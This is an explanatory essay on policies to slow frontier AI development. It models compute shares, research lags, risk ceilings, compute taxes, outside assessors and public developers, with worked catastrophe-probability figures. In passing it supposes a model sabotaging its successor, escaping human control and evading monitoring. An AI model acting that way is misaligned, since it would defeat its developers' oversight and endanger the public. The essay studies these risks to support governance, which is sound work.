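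Unlike the other compute rules, a lag on research models leaves developers free to train new models but stops them from using those models to build the next ones for, say, nine months. Companies would probably release a model to the public before using it in their own research, and the model would have no chance to sabotage its successor until the lag ended. The lag also has little effect if AI contributes little to AI research, so people who doubt a fast takeoff is coming have less reason to oppose it.

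To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but a developer could label capability work as any of these. How long the lag would delay development is also uncertain, because it depends on how much better each new model is at research than the last. In Gan's scenario, the lag has to be 21 months to delay development by one year.

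A risk ceiling limits how much risk a company may create. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk the company was about to create, and the company would have to keep a weighted average of their estimates below the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if assessors do it well. A company that caught a model misbehaving could comply by withdrawing that model or monitoring it more closely, and a company with strong evidence of safety could move faster.

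It is also the hardest rule to check, because nobody can observe the hazard. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is 89 percent, compared with 99 percent at 0.1 percent a month. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the assessors had been right. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. A court could check a compute share against the records, but it would have trouble showing that an expert's judgment was biased.

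### Fixing one outcome lets another vary

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution policy, between taxing emissions and limiting them. Suppose a regulator does not know how much it would cost a factory to cut its emissions. With a tax of $50 a tonne, the factory makes every cut that costs less than $50 a tonne, which might total 100 tonnes or 300. If the regulator instead requires a cut of 200 tonnes, it knows how much the factory will cut, but the last tonne might cost $20 or $90. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit is better when the harm from each extra tonne rises more steeply than the cost of each further cut, and a tax is better when the cost rises more steeply.

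In Gan's analysis of speed caps, the regulator does not know how much protection a month of safety research provides. Rules on compute fix the dates at which capabilities arrive regardless of what safety researchers discover, because the pace of research depends on compute and on the models in use. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling instead fixes the hazard, so the length of the delay depends on that productivity. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the productivity Gan assumes would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government worried about a foreign rival might abandon the ceiling long before such a delay ended.

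The risk left by compute rules varies just as widely. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay development by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points through added exposure. A lag with the same delay raises it by 16.8 points because it adds time late in takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. Under the same assumption about safety research, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because chips accumulate during the pause and the developer then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubled the monthly step hazard, the rapid restart could be the most dangerous part of the policy.

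Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, keeping the full-speed probability of catastrophe at 75 percent and adjusting each rule to cause a year's delay:

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Minimum compute shares** | 15 to 71 lower |
| **Pause with safety research** | 21 to 68 lower |
| **Risk ceiling** | From 24 higher to 74 lower |
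| **Lag on research models** | From 12 higher to 36 lower |

The rules that act early and move compute into safety lowered the risk in every version, while those that delay development late sometimes raised it. This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, because the two differ on whether better AI makes safety research more productive. The group expects capable models to help with alignment, so a month of safety research would be more useful late than early. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research gives the same protection whenever it happens, so an early month protects more of the period that follows. Late delay did well in the versions where safety research improved with capability or compute, or where danger continued after takeoff. A government that does not know which view is right has some reason to start with minimum shares, which did reasonably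 well under both.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

These rules come from a scenario with particular numbers. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a rule that would work whatever a company knows and however willing it is to take risks. In their model, a company raises the level of a technology over a series of periods and can never lower it. More of the technology is either better or worse for society, and people can learn which by using more of it or by waiting at the same level for effects to appear.

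The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it receives more of the gains from a good technology or bears less of the harm from a bad one. Formally, its payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no tax, subsidy, ban or mixture of them gives a regulator a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. Such a limit sets a maximum level for each period and changes as the regulator learns. The maximum should be the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. The guarantee covers every way the company might learn and every appetite for risk of this kind.

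The proof compares the speed limit with direct control. The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. The speed limit always achieves at least that much, because a company more willing to take risks than society is will go slower than the limit only when slowing down is also good for society.

Suppose using the technology is worth 10 to society if it is good and -20 if it is bad, while the company gets 10 if it is good and -5 if it is bad. The regulator thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being good, so society can expect 4 and the limit allows it. If the company's private tests show that the chance is below one third, the company holds back voluntarily and society avoids a loss. If they show a chance of 50 percent, the company goes ahead, though society should expect to lose 5. The limit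 allows this too, because it guarantees only that society can expect at least 4 when all the possible test results are averaged.

Other rules can give the same guarantee. But if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back to influence the new ones.

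The result suits AI in that the regulator only has to know whether a system is above or below a given level, not how much better one level is than another, so it may not need the interval scale that Lewis says is missing. But the model has a single company, so there is no race, and it assumes that the regulator can observe the level perfectly and enforce the limit. A rule with the best worst case may also do worse on average than one designed for how AI companies actually learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

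### Using prices instead of limits

A government could also try to change the pace by making compute more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. If X_p is the compute for performance and X_s the compute for safety, then

performance: p = B × X_p^β

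safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(-θ)

A and B are constants, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Multiplying both uses of compute by c multiplies s by c^(α - θβ), so more compute makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. When developers are identical, a higher price for compute improves safety only if θ is above this threshold. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Starting from an 80 percent chance of safety, doubling all compute raises the chance to about 83 percent if θ is 0.5 and lowers it to about 77 percent if θ is 1.5. If θ is below the threshold, a tax on chips would make AI less safe, because cheaper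 compute leads developers to buy more safety along with more performance.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar ambiguity, in which the effect of extra resources depended on the number of firms. Jensen and colleagues also leave time out of their model, so it cannot show the benefit of using a tax to delay AI.

The effects of subsidies are no more predictable. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely by making the race closer. In Jensen and colleagues' calculations, helping the more careful developer usually improved safety if it was much more careful than its rivals, but often reduced safety if it was only somewhat more careful.

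Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes to tax only the speed-up that comes from cooperation. A matchmaker would help developers share compute, data and research, charge them for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Joining would be voluntary. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which means that it equals the harm the deal does to others by bringing deployment forward:

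fee = λe^(-λτ) × D × 2(k - 1)/μ

Here D is the loss from a catastrophe, λ is the rate at which safety research progresses and τ is the time left for that research before deployment. A deal multiplies the developers' value by k, and that value grows at rate μ anyway.

Kapelko expects companies to gain far more from a deal than they pay, but this is doubtful if D is the size of a real catastrophe. With the invented figures λ = 0.2 a year, τ = 5 years, k = 1.05 and μ = 20 percent a year, the deal brings deployment forward by half a year and the fee is 3.7 percent of D. Two companies, each worth $1 trillion, would together gain $100 billion, so they would pay only if D were below about $2.7 trillion. A bigger deal does not raise this limit, because the fee and the gain grow in proportion. The formula seems to count the speed-up twice, since each company receives only half of the joint gain, but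 correcting this raises the limit only to $5.4 trillion, roughly a twentieth of the world's annual output.

With a larger D, the correct fee would stop the deals, as a tax on harm should, but the matchmaker would then collect nothing for research. Kapelko also shows that the scheme backfires if too much of the research it funds advances capability as well as safety. Even at its best, the scheme only charges for additional speed and would not slow developers below their present pace.

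Weitzman's argument gives another reason to prefer limits to prices for the most dangerous steps. If harm rises very steeply once a system can escape human control, a price set slightly too low could be disastrous, while with a limit set slightly too low we would lose some months of benefits. A limit can prevent the disaster only if it restricts the right quantity.

### What developers can measure now

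*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that a speed cap should limit training compute, which used to look like the natural choice because it is easy to count. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. If algorithms made each operation three times as useful every year, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective training after two years.

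This is less of a problem for limits on research shares. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. A limit on research shares covers those experiments, unlike a cap on the size of a single training run.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts. Developers would cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, which resembles an adaptive speed limit. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

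As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange, explains, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. The figures for OpenAI's models show the problem more sharply:

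| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Developers could also shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

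Anthropic would instead combine several measures, which according to oaoage cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that companies report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate their compute. A regulator would need the compute figures to enforce minimum shares. Anthropic published its own figures for all three, so at least one developer can already produce them, but a regulator would also need someone independent to confirm them.

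### What outside assessors may see and publish

The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the main test of whether outsiders can do this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using material such as a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. The company said it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them.

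METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an assessor with high access can tell the public. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

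Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. This is a problem for a speed cap, because details that would let rivals check one another's compliance may also help them speed up. A regulator could solve part of the problem by reading the full evidence in confidence, but it would still have to interpret that evidence. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

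In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. At both companies, assessors' access depends on an agreement with the company. That may be enough for a voluntary scheme, but a binding cap would need a legal right of access that a company could not withdraw after a bad report. Assessors would also have to produce figures they do not yet provide. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimate of risk.

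Even with such a right, government evaluators might be unable to slow anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, and would do little to deter developers if CAISI were overworked.

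The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they are not a speed cap because the Act does not limit how quickly a company may improve its models. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating testing inside a company, and most of the speed comes from internal research.

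### Antitrust and an industry-run cap

Developers could agree on a cap among themselves instead of waiting for legislation. Competition law makes this risky, because an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked for government help partly for this reason. However, US law does not automatically condemn every agreement between rivals. Gan notes that the Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

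It is unclear whether a speed cap would pass that test. A cap on the share of compute used for research moves compute to customers, who get more service from current models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. It does support treating an agreement on research pace or safety standards differently from one on prices or sales, although Gan does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Established companies could use meetings about the cap to coordinate on other things, or write a standard that newcomers could not afford to meet. If a government set the cap and chose the assessors, companies would have less need to negotiate with one another, and Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture would be easier to answer.

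## Setting how tight the cap should be

A government that has decided what to limit still has to choose how strict the limit should be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. Because a foreign rival might overtake a slower developer, the regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline limits the time available to meet a tight ceiling. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

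### The least that any rule needs

The ceiling in Gan's example is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At the end of takeoff, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if developers had learned nothing from safety research. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The rate is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

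Safety research usually gets 5 percent of compute, and at that share a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Giving safety research all the compute multiplies its share by 20, so the half that depends on compute runs about 4.5 times as fast and learning as a whole runs 2.74 times as fast. Each halving of the hazard then takes 2.94 months. Meeting the ceiling takes 5.84 halvings, so developers need at least 17.2 months.

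Developers have 30 months before the deadline, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so no rule can satisfy both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. This means that a month of safety research at the usual share has to remove at least 4.8 percent of later hazard. Pausing or reordering the work cannot change this limit, because developers need the knowledge before they finish the last model.

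A workable rule needs more than this minimum, because the calculation assumes that safety researchers have every chip for 30 months, which leaves none for building the models. It also ignores step hazard.

### Learning first, then replaying

Gan's own solution is a policy called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, developers put all their compute into safety research while capability stands still. They then follow the full-speed path exactly, one year late.

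The second stage takes only a small share of a developer's compute because compute keeps growing. After a year, the developer has four times as much, so research that would have taken half of its compute on the original date now takes 12.5 percent. The same is true at every later point on the path, which means the developer can repeat the whole path with 12.5 percent of its compute and use the other 87.5 percent for safety research.

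Learning during the replay is therefore almost as fast as if all resources went to safety research. The replay also adds step hazard, which doubles the last model's hazard in this scenario, so developers need to halve hazard one more time than the minimum. Both promises hold under learn-then-replay if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, which means it removes at least 5.8 percent of later hazard a month at its usual share of resources. If its productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times what Gan assumes, Gan neither finds a rule that works nor shows that none exists.

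At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers get no service for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years because growth in compute and quality makes the later years much more valuable. Gan's model doesn't include revenue, but a company with no paying customers for 30 months would need another source of funding.

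Better evidence about how productive safety research is would make the promises cheaper to keep. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed value could let developers learn for only 7.5 months. During the replay, 21 percent of compute would go to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent. This version saves money because developers do less safety research, so at the assumed productivity it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent under the stricter version.

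The ceiling itself guarantees much less than these figures suggest. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan also simulated a developer that runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. At the assumed productivity it keeps both promises, yet the probability of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. A monthly ceiling prevents brief periods of extreme danger but lets moderate danger continue for many months. To limit the total risk, a regulator would also need a budget for cumulative hazard, which Gan suggests but does not develop.

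### Where the freed compute goes

In Gan's model of the race between developers, the best common research share that delays arrival by at most 12 months leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. The probability under learn-then-replay is 8 percent, even though takeoff finishes in month 30 under both policies.

The two papers' scenarios don't explain the gap between 47 and 8 percent. Both use the same full-speed takeoff and risk, the same growth in compute, the same split between state and step hazard, and the same rate of safety learning. They differ in the productivity of safety research, which is only 0.69 times as high in the 8 percent estimate as in the 47 percent one. With the higher productivity, learn-then-replay leaves 2 percent, so the gap would be even wider.

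The race model holds safety research at 5 percent of compute, so the compute that developers take from capability research goes to customers. Gan's results for other policies show how much this matters. Each policy below delays the end of takeoff by a year, and all the figures assume the same productivity:

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
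| **Steady slowdown, freed compute to customers** | 7.7% | 5% | 47% |
| **Steady slowdown with more safety research** | 7.7% | 25% | 16% |
| **Year's pause with research compute moved to safety, then replay** | 0%, then 12.5% | 55%, then 5% | 15% |
| **Year with all compute on safety, then replay** | 0%, then 12.5% | 100%, then 5% | 9% |
| **Year with all compute on safety, then replay with spare compute on safety** | 0%, then 12.5% | 100%, then 87.5% | 2% |

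Each capability arrives on the same date in both of the first two rows. Moving a fifth of compute from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 31 points. Customers still get 67 percent of compute, more than the 45 percent they get at full speed, although the models they use improve more slowly. A government that has already accepted a year's delay therefore gets most of the available benefit by adding a safety minimum, without cutting customers off.

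Delay without the safety research is a poor trade by comparison. In Gan's paper on allocating compute, customer-funded safety work reached 51 percent with no delay. Safety research started with more than a third of compute and fell to 5 percent by the middle of the capability index. A constant safety share with the same loss to customers left 58 percent.

All of this assumes that more compute produces more safety knowledge. If a shortage of ideas or skilled researchers held safety work back instead, extra chips would add little. If they added nothing, the first two rows of the table would both show 47 percent.

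A regulator also has to keep limiting research after a pause. In the replay, developers return to their original pace using a much smaller share of their compute. If they put half of it back into capability research, a 12-month pause near the start would delay the end of takeoff by less than six months. The probability of catastrophe after a pause like the one in the third row would then be about 20 percent instead of 15 percent.

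### When slowing down raises the risk

A pause adds safety knowledge but prolongs exposure to the current models. If developers then resume the same path, a short pause lowers total hazard when

monthly gain in safety knowledge × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of the current model

At the start of takeoff, the hazard still ahead is 1.386 and the current model's hazard is 0.00235 a month. The usual safety share adds 0.086 to safety knowledge each month, so the left side of the inequality is 1.386 × 0.086 = 0.119, about 50 times the current model's hazard on the right. As capability rises, the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead, until the inequality reverses.

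The date when it reverses depends on what developers do with their compute during the pause:

| Use of compute during the pause | Hazard ahead must exceed this many months of current exposure | A pause helps until |
|---|---|---|
| **All to customers** | 23 | Month 14.8 |
| **Usual 5 percent to safety** | 12 | Month 15.9 |
| **Research compute moved to safety** | 5 | Month 16.7 |

A full-speed takeoff ends in month 18, so in all three cases a pause in the last month does harm. This is a problem because a frightening discovery about a very capable model is what would lead a government to order a pause. The calculation assumes that the current model stays in use. Withdrawing it or restricting what it can do would lower the exposure, so an emergency pause should include those measures.

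Weak safety research also makes delay more likely to backfire. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything, because the wait adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and the faster progress afterwards, with more chips, removes 0.201. As capability rises, that benefit shrinks relative to the hazard added by waiting. A pause in which nobody learns anything breaks even if it starts in month 12.8, and raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points if it starts in month 15.

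A hazard ceiling can make things worse in the same way. Suppose safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes but full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling then faces an 82 percent risk of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the risk is 95 percent. Each month is safer than the worst months at full speed, but slowing down adds so many months that the total risk is higher. But if weaker safety research also makes full speed more dangerous, the same ceiling at half the productivity lowers the risk from about 94 to 88 percent, though the developer misses the deadline by almost 21 months.

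In the baseline, delay helps whatever the balance between state and step hazard. The added exposure from an extra month of delay cancels only about a quarter of what that month gains through learning. If all the hazard were state hazard, the added exposure would roughly double, which is still well below the benefit. However, slowing down always backfires if all the hazard is state hazard and every level of capability is equally dangerous, because total hazard then depends only on how long takeoff lasts. Delay helps in Gan's scenario mainly because the danger ahead is much greater than the danger now. Someone who worries mostly about the misuse of existing models, and expects later ones to be little worse, has much less reason to want a slower pace.

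A very short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. If takeoff at full speed lasts nine months, a month of delay removes 0.110 of cumulative hazard through learning but adds back 0.064 through exposure, more than half of the reduction. Gan's formulas, extended to still shorter takeoffs, imply that a small cut in the research share raises the risk when takeoff at full speed lasts less than about five and a half months. A pause at the start would still help, because the first model is far less dangerous than later ones. So the faster a government expects takeoff to be, the more it should prefer an early pause to a slightly slower pace throughout.

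### Early and late pauses

The AI Futures Project and Bostrom both prefer to slow down late, an approach that Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan tested this preference with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety, followed by a replay. The test varied how much more productive safety research becomes during takeoff, and how much of the early knowledge still applies to the final models:

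| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Catastrophe probability, pausing at once | Catastrophe probability, pausing in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| **Tripled** | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| **Unchanged** | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| **Tripled** | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes happen together. Even then, the best time to pause is month 9.2, before capability has risen even a fifth of the way to its level at the end of takeoff, because most of the progress comes in the last few months.

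These results do not refute the case for a late pause. Its supporters may expect AI to make safety research ten or a hundred times as productive, and the highest figure Gan tested was three times. But pausing too late could be much worse than pausing too early. In the last row, pausing too early raises the probability of catastrophe by 3 points. At full speed, the hazard in the last days of takeoff reaches 1.2 a month, equivalent to a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. A government planning a late pause would have to know how far takeoff had gone to within a month or two.

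A longer takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best starting month in the last row moves to month 26, and waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 31 to 25 percent.

A hazard ceiling further restricts when a pause can start, since a pause cannot undo an earlier breach. Under the assumptions in the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month. If the ceiling is 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, developers learn too little that will still apply to the final models, and if it starts later, they have already broken the ceiling. They therefore have to pause later than the month that would minimise total risk.

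Learn-then-replay also works less well if early knowledge stops applying later. If only half of it still applies at the end, the policy requires safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, compared with 0.69 times if all of it still applies. This is the weak point of learning first, because early models may not show the failures that appear late in takeoff.

### Where the inputs come from

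The 75 percent figure, the one-year delay and the ceiling of around 1 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offered its risk figures "for the sake of example".

The year's delay is based on an estimate of how quickly China could catch up. The group put the American lead at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to close it if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same effect, with a follower gaining less from the leader as the gap closes. If the estimate is right, developers that pause for 12 months would resume just as China catches up, so a cautious government would want some margin.

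The ceiling is harder to justify. The AI Futures Project said that its 40 percent probability of catastrophe under outside risk assessment meant an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Spreading 40 percent evenly over 18 months gives about 0.95 percent, but the system is supposed to add time, and over 30 months the average is 0.57 percent. The 1 percent figure therefore seems to leave out the delay. The group also said that the maximum should be above the average, since the early months are less dangerous. Gan's 1.6 percent is instead the ceiling at which a developer that slows down only when it has to would use up exactly 12 months of delay.

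Tighter promises require more productive safety research. The figures below apply Gan's formulas to a ceiling of 1 percent and a six-month deadline, again as multiples of the assumed productivity:

| Ceiling per company | Longest delay | No rule works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.6% a month** | 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| **1% a month** | 12 months | 0.64 | 0.77 |
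| **1.6% a month** | 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| **1% a month** | 6 months | 0.80 | 1.01 |

Halving the permitted delay raises the requirement more than lowering the ceiling by over a third does. With both changes, learn-then-replay no longer works, even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

Assuming a full-speed probability of catastrophe below 75 percent greatly reduces the risks but may not change these thresholds. Gan reran the calculation with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion to the hazard, and got thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 each time. If the regulator instead kept the ceiling at 1.6 percent when the full-speed probability was 25 percent, the same formulas would give 0.35 and 0.46. Where freed compute goes still matters when the full-speed probability is 25 percent. A steady slowdown would leave the probability of catastrophe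 at about 12 percent if 5 percent of compute went to safety, and about 4 percent if 25 percent did.

The length of takeoff affects how many services are lost more than it affects feasibility. With a 36-month takeoff, Gan's thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learn-then-replay forgoes 43 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent, because customers wait four years. Gan treats 36 months as a slow case, but the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles that are all longer than that, at 3.6 to 15.5 years.

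The least reliable input is the productivity of safety research, assumed to be 8.3 percent a month. Gan derived this rate from the 40 percent figure, which was an illustrative guess by the AI Futures Project. The derivation treats the proposed system of risk assessment as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share and the stock of chips frozen, but the AI Futures Project did not describe such a pause. A regulator that cannot show that safety research removes at least 4.8 percent of later hazard a month has no basis for promising both this ceiling and this deadline. It could still set minimum compute shares, which fix the dates in advance, and say openly that the remaining risk is unknown.

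## Working out when a government-owned developer slows the race

A government can come to own an AI developer by founding a new one, which adds a competitor to the race, or by taking over an existing company, which leaves the number of competitors the same but changes one competitor's goals. In the two-company example, the state had taken over A, and A slowed down because it took the public's losses into account. If the state had founded a third company instead, A and B would both have stayed private, with much the same reasons to go fast. Founding a developer can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in circumstances where taking one over would lower it.

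### Public firms in innovation races

A mixed oligopoly is a market in which a few public and private firms compete. The private firms maximise profit, while the public firms maximise welfare, usually defined as the sum of consumers' gains and all firms' profits. Poyago-Theotoky's *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* surveys this research and describes the public firm as a tool for correcting market failures.

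Private firms can do too much or too little research and development. They do too much if the winner takes the whole prize and nobody can copy the invention, because each is trying to win a prize that would otherwise go to its rival. They do too little if copying is easy, because each would rather wait and use what the others find.

*Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) studies a race of the first kind, in which two private firms overspend because they duplicate each other's work. If a public firm replaces one of them, the public firm and its private rival each invest less than the original firms did. The invention arrives later on average, but welfare is higher. This is a result about takeover, since the number of firms stays at two.

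A similar race in *Public regulation of R&D racings*, a preliminary conference draft by Bontems and Vercammen (2006), is simple enough to calculate. Each firm chooses its own probability of success, x, at a cost proportional to x². If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. Suppose that the invention is worth 100 both to its owner and to society, and that research costs 100x². These invented figures give:

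| | First firm's chance of success | Second firm's chance of success | Chance that anyone succeeds | Expected value minus research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two private firms** | 40% | 40% | 64% | 32.0 |
| **First firm private, second public** | 43% | 29% | 59% | 32.7 |
| **Best for society** | 33% | 33% | 56% | 33.3 |

A private firm gains from success even when its rival would have succeeded anyway. The public firm cares only whether somebody makes the invention, so it gains from its own success only when the rival fails. It therefore tries less hard than a private firm would, and society saves more on research than it loses through the lower chance of an invention.

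The private firm, however, responds by trying harder, the opposite of what Delbono and Denicolò found. In Bontems and Vercammen's model, each firm gets a single attempt, so when one tries less hard, the prize becomes easier for the other to win. When firms compete to finish first, a slower rival can give a firm less reason to hurry. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether private developers would slow down alongside a public one.

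A public firm can also be faster than its private rival. Suppose society would gain 150 from the invention while its owner still gets 100. The public firm then chooses a 46 percent chance of success and the private firm chooses 38 percent. This makes an invention more likely than it would be with two private firms. Transformative AI could bring customers gains far larger than its developers' profits. A state developer that counted those gains but underestimated the danger could go faster than a company.

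In the survey's basic model of an ordinary goods market, a public firm raises welfare only if it has few private rivals. With one simple choice of costs, public ownership is better when there are one or two private rivals, and private ownership is better when there are three or more, because the public firm takes on production that its rivals could do more cheaply. In a later model that includes research, privatisation is also better when there are many private firms.

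None of these models includes a catastrophe. The public firm in them corrects wasteful spending. A public AI developer would have to correct the hazard that developers impose on everyone else, so the results carry over only if the public developer takes that hazard into account and acts on it.

### Adding a cautious developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do include a catastrophe, and they consider a government entering the race rather than taking over a private developer. They conclude that a cautious public developer, meaning one that puts safety ahead of speed, can improve welfare, but only "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to behave more cautiously.

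The second benefit depends on whether rivals believe the government-owned developer's commitment. In the model, a developer that convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its rivals to slow down as well. A public mandate might be more convincing than a company's promise, because the developer would not answer to shareholders who want it to win the race. In the same model, however, each additional competitor shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Adding a public developer therefore helps only if its own safer work and the caution it prompts in rivals outweigh the effect of having one more competitor.

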